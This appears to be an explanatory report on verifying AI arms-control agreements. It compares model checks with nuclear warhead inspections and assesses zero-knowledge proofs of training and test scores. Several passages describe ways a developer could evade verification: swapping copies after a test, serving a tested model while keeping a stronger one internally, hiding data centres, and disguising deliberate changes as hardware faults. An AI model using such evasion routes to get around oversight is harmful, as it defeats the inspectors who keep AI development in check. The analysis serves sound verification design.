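Checking that two copies of a model are identical is much easier than checking that two warheads are. A model's fingerprint changes if even one weight does, and comparing fingerprints involves none of the noise, misalignment or natural variation that complicate comparing warheads.

A drawback of this exactness is that even a small, harmless correction to a model produces a fingerprint that looks as different from the old one as an unrelated model's would. The inspector can't tell from the fingerprints whether the developer fixed a minor fault or removed the safety training, so the developer would have to repeat the test.

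A warhead is also a single object in a single place, and a country that has dismantled it can't use it. A company can copy a model, pass the test with one copy and alter another, and it can't show that it has deleted every copy. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a proposal that would use proofs of memory erasure to show what a data centre is doing. Baker and colleagues sketch a related check, in which a monitoring device fills a cluster's memory with random data and then tests whether the cluster can return it. If the data fill the memory, there is no room left for a model. This could show that particular machines no longer hold the weights in memory, but it couldn't rule out a copy on a disk or in another building.

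The two inspections also differ in aim, since comparing a warhead with a reference establishes what the object is, while testing a model is meant to establish what it can do. A test score is therefore more like the older attribute checks and shares their weakness, which is that a cheat who knows the criteria can prepare for them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but finds no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen.

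Some parts of a warhead inspection work better with models than with warheads, and others don't carry over at all.

| Part of a warhead inspection | Counterpart for a model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector randomly assigns detectors to objects | Random challenges in a proof; questions chosen after the developer commits to the weights | Very well, since computers can make many random checks quickly |
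| Host preloads the detectors to hide the design | Random masks and hiding commitments | Very well, since no noise or misalignment can leak the secret |
| Both sides examine the equipment | Published proof-checking software that each side runs on its own computer | Well for proofs, poorly for enclaves |
| Inspector takes the reference from a deployed missile | Inspector checks random answers from the service that customers use | Partly |
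| Seals and escorts keep track of the object | Tracking the chips that run models | Poorly, since chips can run any model |
| Country dismantles the warhead while inspectors watch | None | Not at all |

Checking a public AI service gives weaker assurance than taking a reference warhead from a deployed missile. A company can serve the tested model to its customers and keep a stronger, untested one for its own use without the risk a country would take by deploying fake warheads.

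### What nuclear inspectors learned

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how countries have checked three kinds of agreement: promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used inspection system had no known major failure. This record is encouraging but limited, because neither the United States nor Russia is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed. Nobody knows whether the inspections would have caught it.

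The inspections relied on simple compromises. The host escorted the inspectors, supplied some of their equipment and examined the rest. The inspectors could use calibration standards to check the equipment for sabotage. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. An inspector who learns only a model's total score gets a similarly limited view.

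Weaker systems failed mainly because inspectors didn't look in the right places. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, originally concentrated on the facilities countries declared. As far as Baker could establish, no country tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran built secret facilities instead. By 1991, Iraq had come close to making a weapon, using buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Even perfect proofs about declared models would leave a similar gap, because a country could cheat by training an undeclared one.

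In the 1960s, the IAEA expanded its inspections from research reactors to all declared nuclear facilities. After the discovery in Iraq, it gained wider powers to look for secret sites. Baker recommends building an AI inspection system in similar steps, with rules that leave room to strengthen it. The IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, but those that needed ratification by national legislatures took years longer and still don't apply everywhere.

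Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking an AI treaty would be no harder than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. This conclusion applies to rules about training models on thousands of specialised chips that have verification features built in. Inspectors can count chips and visit the buildings that house them, much as they do with nuclear material. The study doesn't examine whether inspectors could rely on a cryptographically proven test score.

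### What proofs could contribute to an agreement

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed enforcing rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips. A 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, quotes his objection that cryptographic proofs could not efficiently handle long training runs for models with billions of weights.

Baker and colleagues give a fuller account of what inspectors would have to establish:

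- The declared models and their outputs came from the declared calculations.
- Those models have the required properties, such as a low score on a test of dangerous abilities.
- Nobody is using known data centres for large, undeclared projects.
- Nobody has hidden data centres, or large collections of chips elsewhere, that could be used to break the rules.

The proofs described so far help with only the first two points. A country that wants to cheat needs to defeat only the weakest check, so a stronger proof of a test score adds little if a data centre is easy to hide.

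The paper describes six largely independent ways to cover all four points. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence services. The human methods are easier to start using, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

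Baker and colleagues do not include zero-knowledge proofs among the six and mention them only in an appendix, objecting that proofs reveal a model's architecture and need about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model. This figure comes from inference, though later papers have cited it as the overhead for proving training. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model, which the paper counts as one token. The same model normally produces 668 tokens a second on the same type of GPU, which gives a ratio of about 536,000 (803 × 668).

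But zkLLM's pass covered 2,048 tokens. If a developer proves a finished text in a single pass, as newer systems do, the same timings give an overhead factor of about 260. FlashProve has since reduced that factor to between 72 and 94. The objection that proofs take too much computation is therefore much weaker for test results than in early 2025, at least for answers short enough for the prover to handle.

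The objection about architecture still mostly holds, and a government might treat an architecture as a state secret.

An agreement that only required companies to serve the models they said they were serving would be easier to check. Inspectors would need to establish only the first point on the list, and proofs could provide much of the evidence. A promise that nobody will build a certain kind of model is much harder to check because it covers models that nobody has declared.

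### Proving how a model was trained

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of training could become practical if the developer proved only randomly chosen parts of a run. Their proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a combined fingerprint of the training data, the initial weights and a secret description of the model and training procedure.
2. At every training step, the developer's computers make fingerprints of selected intermediate values and add them to a chain that the developer can't rewrite after an auditor has signed it. A separate device makes fingerprints of the messages passing between machines.
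3. The auditor picks a step and a part of the calculation at random. The developer repeats that part and proves that a sample of its values is correct and agrees with the earlier fingerprints.

Without the separate device, a developer could invent consistent records of training that never happened. The proof can also include a running total of the computing used, so the developer can't produce a valid proof after exceeding an agreed limit. Unlike most proofs of inference, the proof would check the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually performed. The description of the architecture would stay secret, though the auditor could work out the number of layers and the approximate size of the model.

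The estimated cost to the developer is 2 to 10% of the training budget, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the chips give exactly the same results each time, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate at 1.6 to 8.2%. They base that figure on a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs and apply it to a model with 405 billion weights. They also assume faster fingerprinting software than they have now. With their current software, the total would be about 3 to 12%.

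These figures don't include the computing needed to make the proofs. At the proving speed the paper assumes, proving one full training step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours, or roughly 0.07% of the run's total GPU time. If the developer cheated in 1% of the steps, inspectors would again need about 300 random checks for a 95% chance of catching it, and fully proving that many steps would use more than a fifth of the run's GPU time. The paper estimates that proofs would use a fraction of a percent of the training budget, but it assumes a mix of checks, many of them much smaller than a full step.

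Sampling within a step has limits too. A check of 4,605 random values is almost certain to find an error if at least 1% of them are wrong. If only one value in a million is wrong, the chance of finding an error is about 0.5%. Sampling may therefore be enough to catch a developer who trained a different model, but not one who made a few carefully chosen changes.

The team expects a working demonstration within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specialised verification chips. This is optimistic, since the paper lists thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a proof of the backward part of training, which works out how to adjust each weight, for a complete language model in floating-point arithmetic. The first target is a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than the 405-billion-weight model in the cost estimates. If that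 fails, the team would have to redesign the protocol. Hardware faults are another problem, because a large run may contain hundreds of random errors and a cheat could try to pass off deliberate changes as random errors too.

The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread across several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers increasingly depend on the first two.

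The scheme could show where a set of weights came from, but the developer would have to prove the test score separately, using the same weights. If an agreement limits what a model can do, inspectors may not need the training history. The developer can prove how the finished model performs on inputs the auditor chooses, as in *zkLLMPoT*. Xia and colleagues note that the computation this requires doesn't depend on the length of training. But if an agreement limits how much computing a developer may use for training, the finished model's score can't replace records of the training run.

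### Who would choose the test?

Governments would first have to agree on what counts as passing. Baker and colleagues warn that a technical rule, such as a maximum benchmark score, may not capture what a treaty is meant to prevent. The tests would also have to change as models improved. If every new set of questions needed ratification, inspectors could soon be testing for abilities that no longer mattered. The IAEA's experience suggests letting a technical committee replace questions within agreed limits.

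Secrecy makes the choice harder. A government might not want to show a rival its questions about biological weapons, since the questions could contain dangerous information. MPC and enclaves can hide the questions, but the developer might then worry that the other side had chosen them to extract trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the test release only a pass or a fail. This limits espionage, but it also gives the developer little evidence for challenging an unfair result.

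The inspectors could work for an international body, as the IAEA's do, or for the countries themselves, as American and Soviet inspectors did. Developers would have less reason to suspect an international body of stealing their secrets, but it would take longer to set up and have no intelligence service of its own. As a compromise, a national office could employ people from other countries to conduct interviews. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought an international AI regulator might not be realistic in the near term, and proposed that standards bodies such as ISO and IEEE agree on methods and national authorities accredit outside evaluators. This could work between allies, but rivals would still need a reason to trust each other's accredited evaluators.

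### Who would certify the software and the chips?

Proof-checking software has an advantage over most inspection equipment because countries don't have to share it. If the protocol is public, each government can write its own verifier and run it on computers it trusts. Baker and colleagues point out that publishing inspection methods often helps cheats look for weaknesses, but a sound proof system stays secure even when everyone knows how it works. Experts from several countries would still have to check that the statement being proved matches the treaty's rule, and to check again whenever the test changed.

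The developer's hardware doesn't affect soundness. A developer can make the proof on chips from any country, and a false proof should still fail when inspectors check it on their own computer. Enclaves, by contrast, require both sides to trust the chips. A country that buys foreign chips may fear a backdoor, while foreign inspectors may fear that the host has tampered with the chips. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. *AViD Workshop 2026* says attestations from inside an adversary's data centre are unlikely to be sufficient on their own.

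Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and compare them with the published design. The manufacturer would have to disclose that design, and experts would have to examine it for back doors. If they found a flaw that software couldn't fix, the owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A small, jointly guarded computing centre may be more practical for tests. In the arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and protect the computers, while the host controls what leaves the building. The model weights and the test questions could both go in, and only the agreed result would come out. Walls and guards would provide much of the protection that an enclave gets from the chip. The two sides would still have to trust the test software and prevent leaks through cables, radio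 signals or staff. But a test needs far fewer computers than a public AI service, so the countries would have much less to inspect.

A treaty would also have to specify what happens when there is no valid proof, since a developer might have a real software fault or might be pretending to have one. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then investigating more closely and, in extreme cases, demanding that computers be switched off while inspectors investigate. Countries would have to agree on deadlines in advance, or a developer could indefinitely delay disclosing a failed test.

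### Has any government adopted these proofs?

None of these studies reports that a government or international agreement has adopted or funded cryptographic proofs for checking AI models. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ training operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that enforcement relies on what developers report.

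Baker and colleagues list only philanthropic funding for related hardware: $4.1 million in 2024 for verification devices attached to chips, and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for a wider range of hardware. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop in May 2026, and its organisers offered small research grants. *AViD Workshop 2026* says many of the methods discussed there were not ready to deploy at scale. It says demand is more immediate for proofs of which model is running, partly because developers want to know if an insider has tampered with their models.
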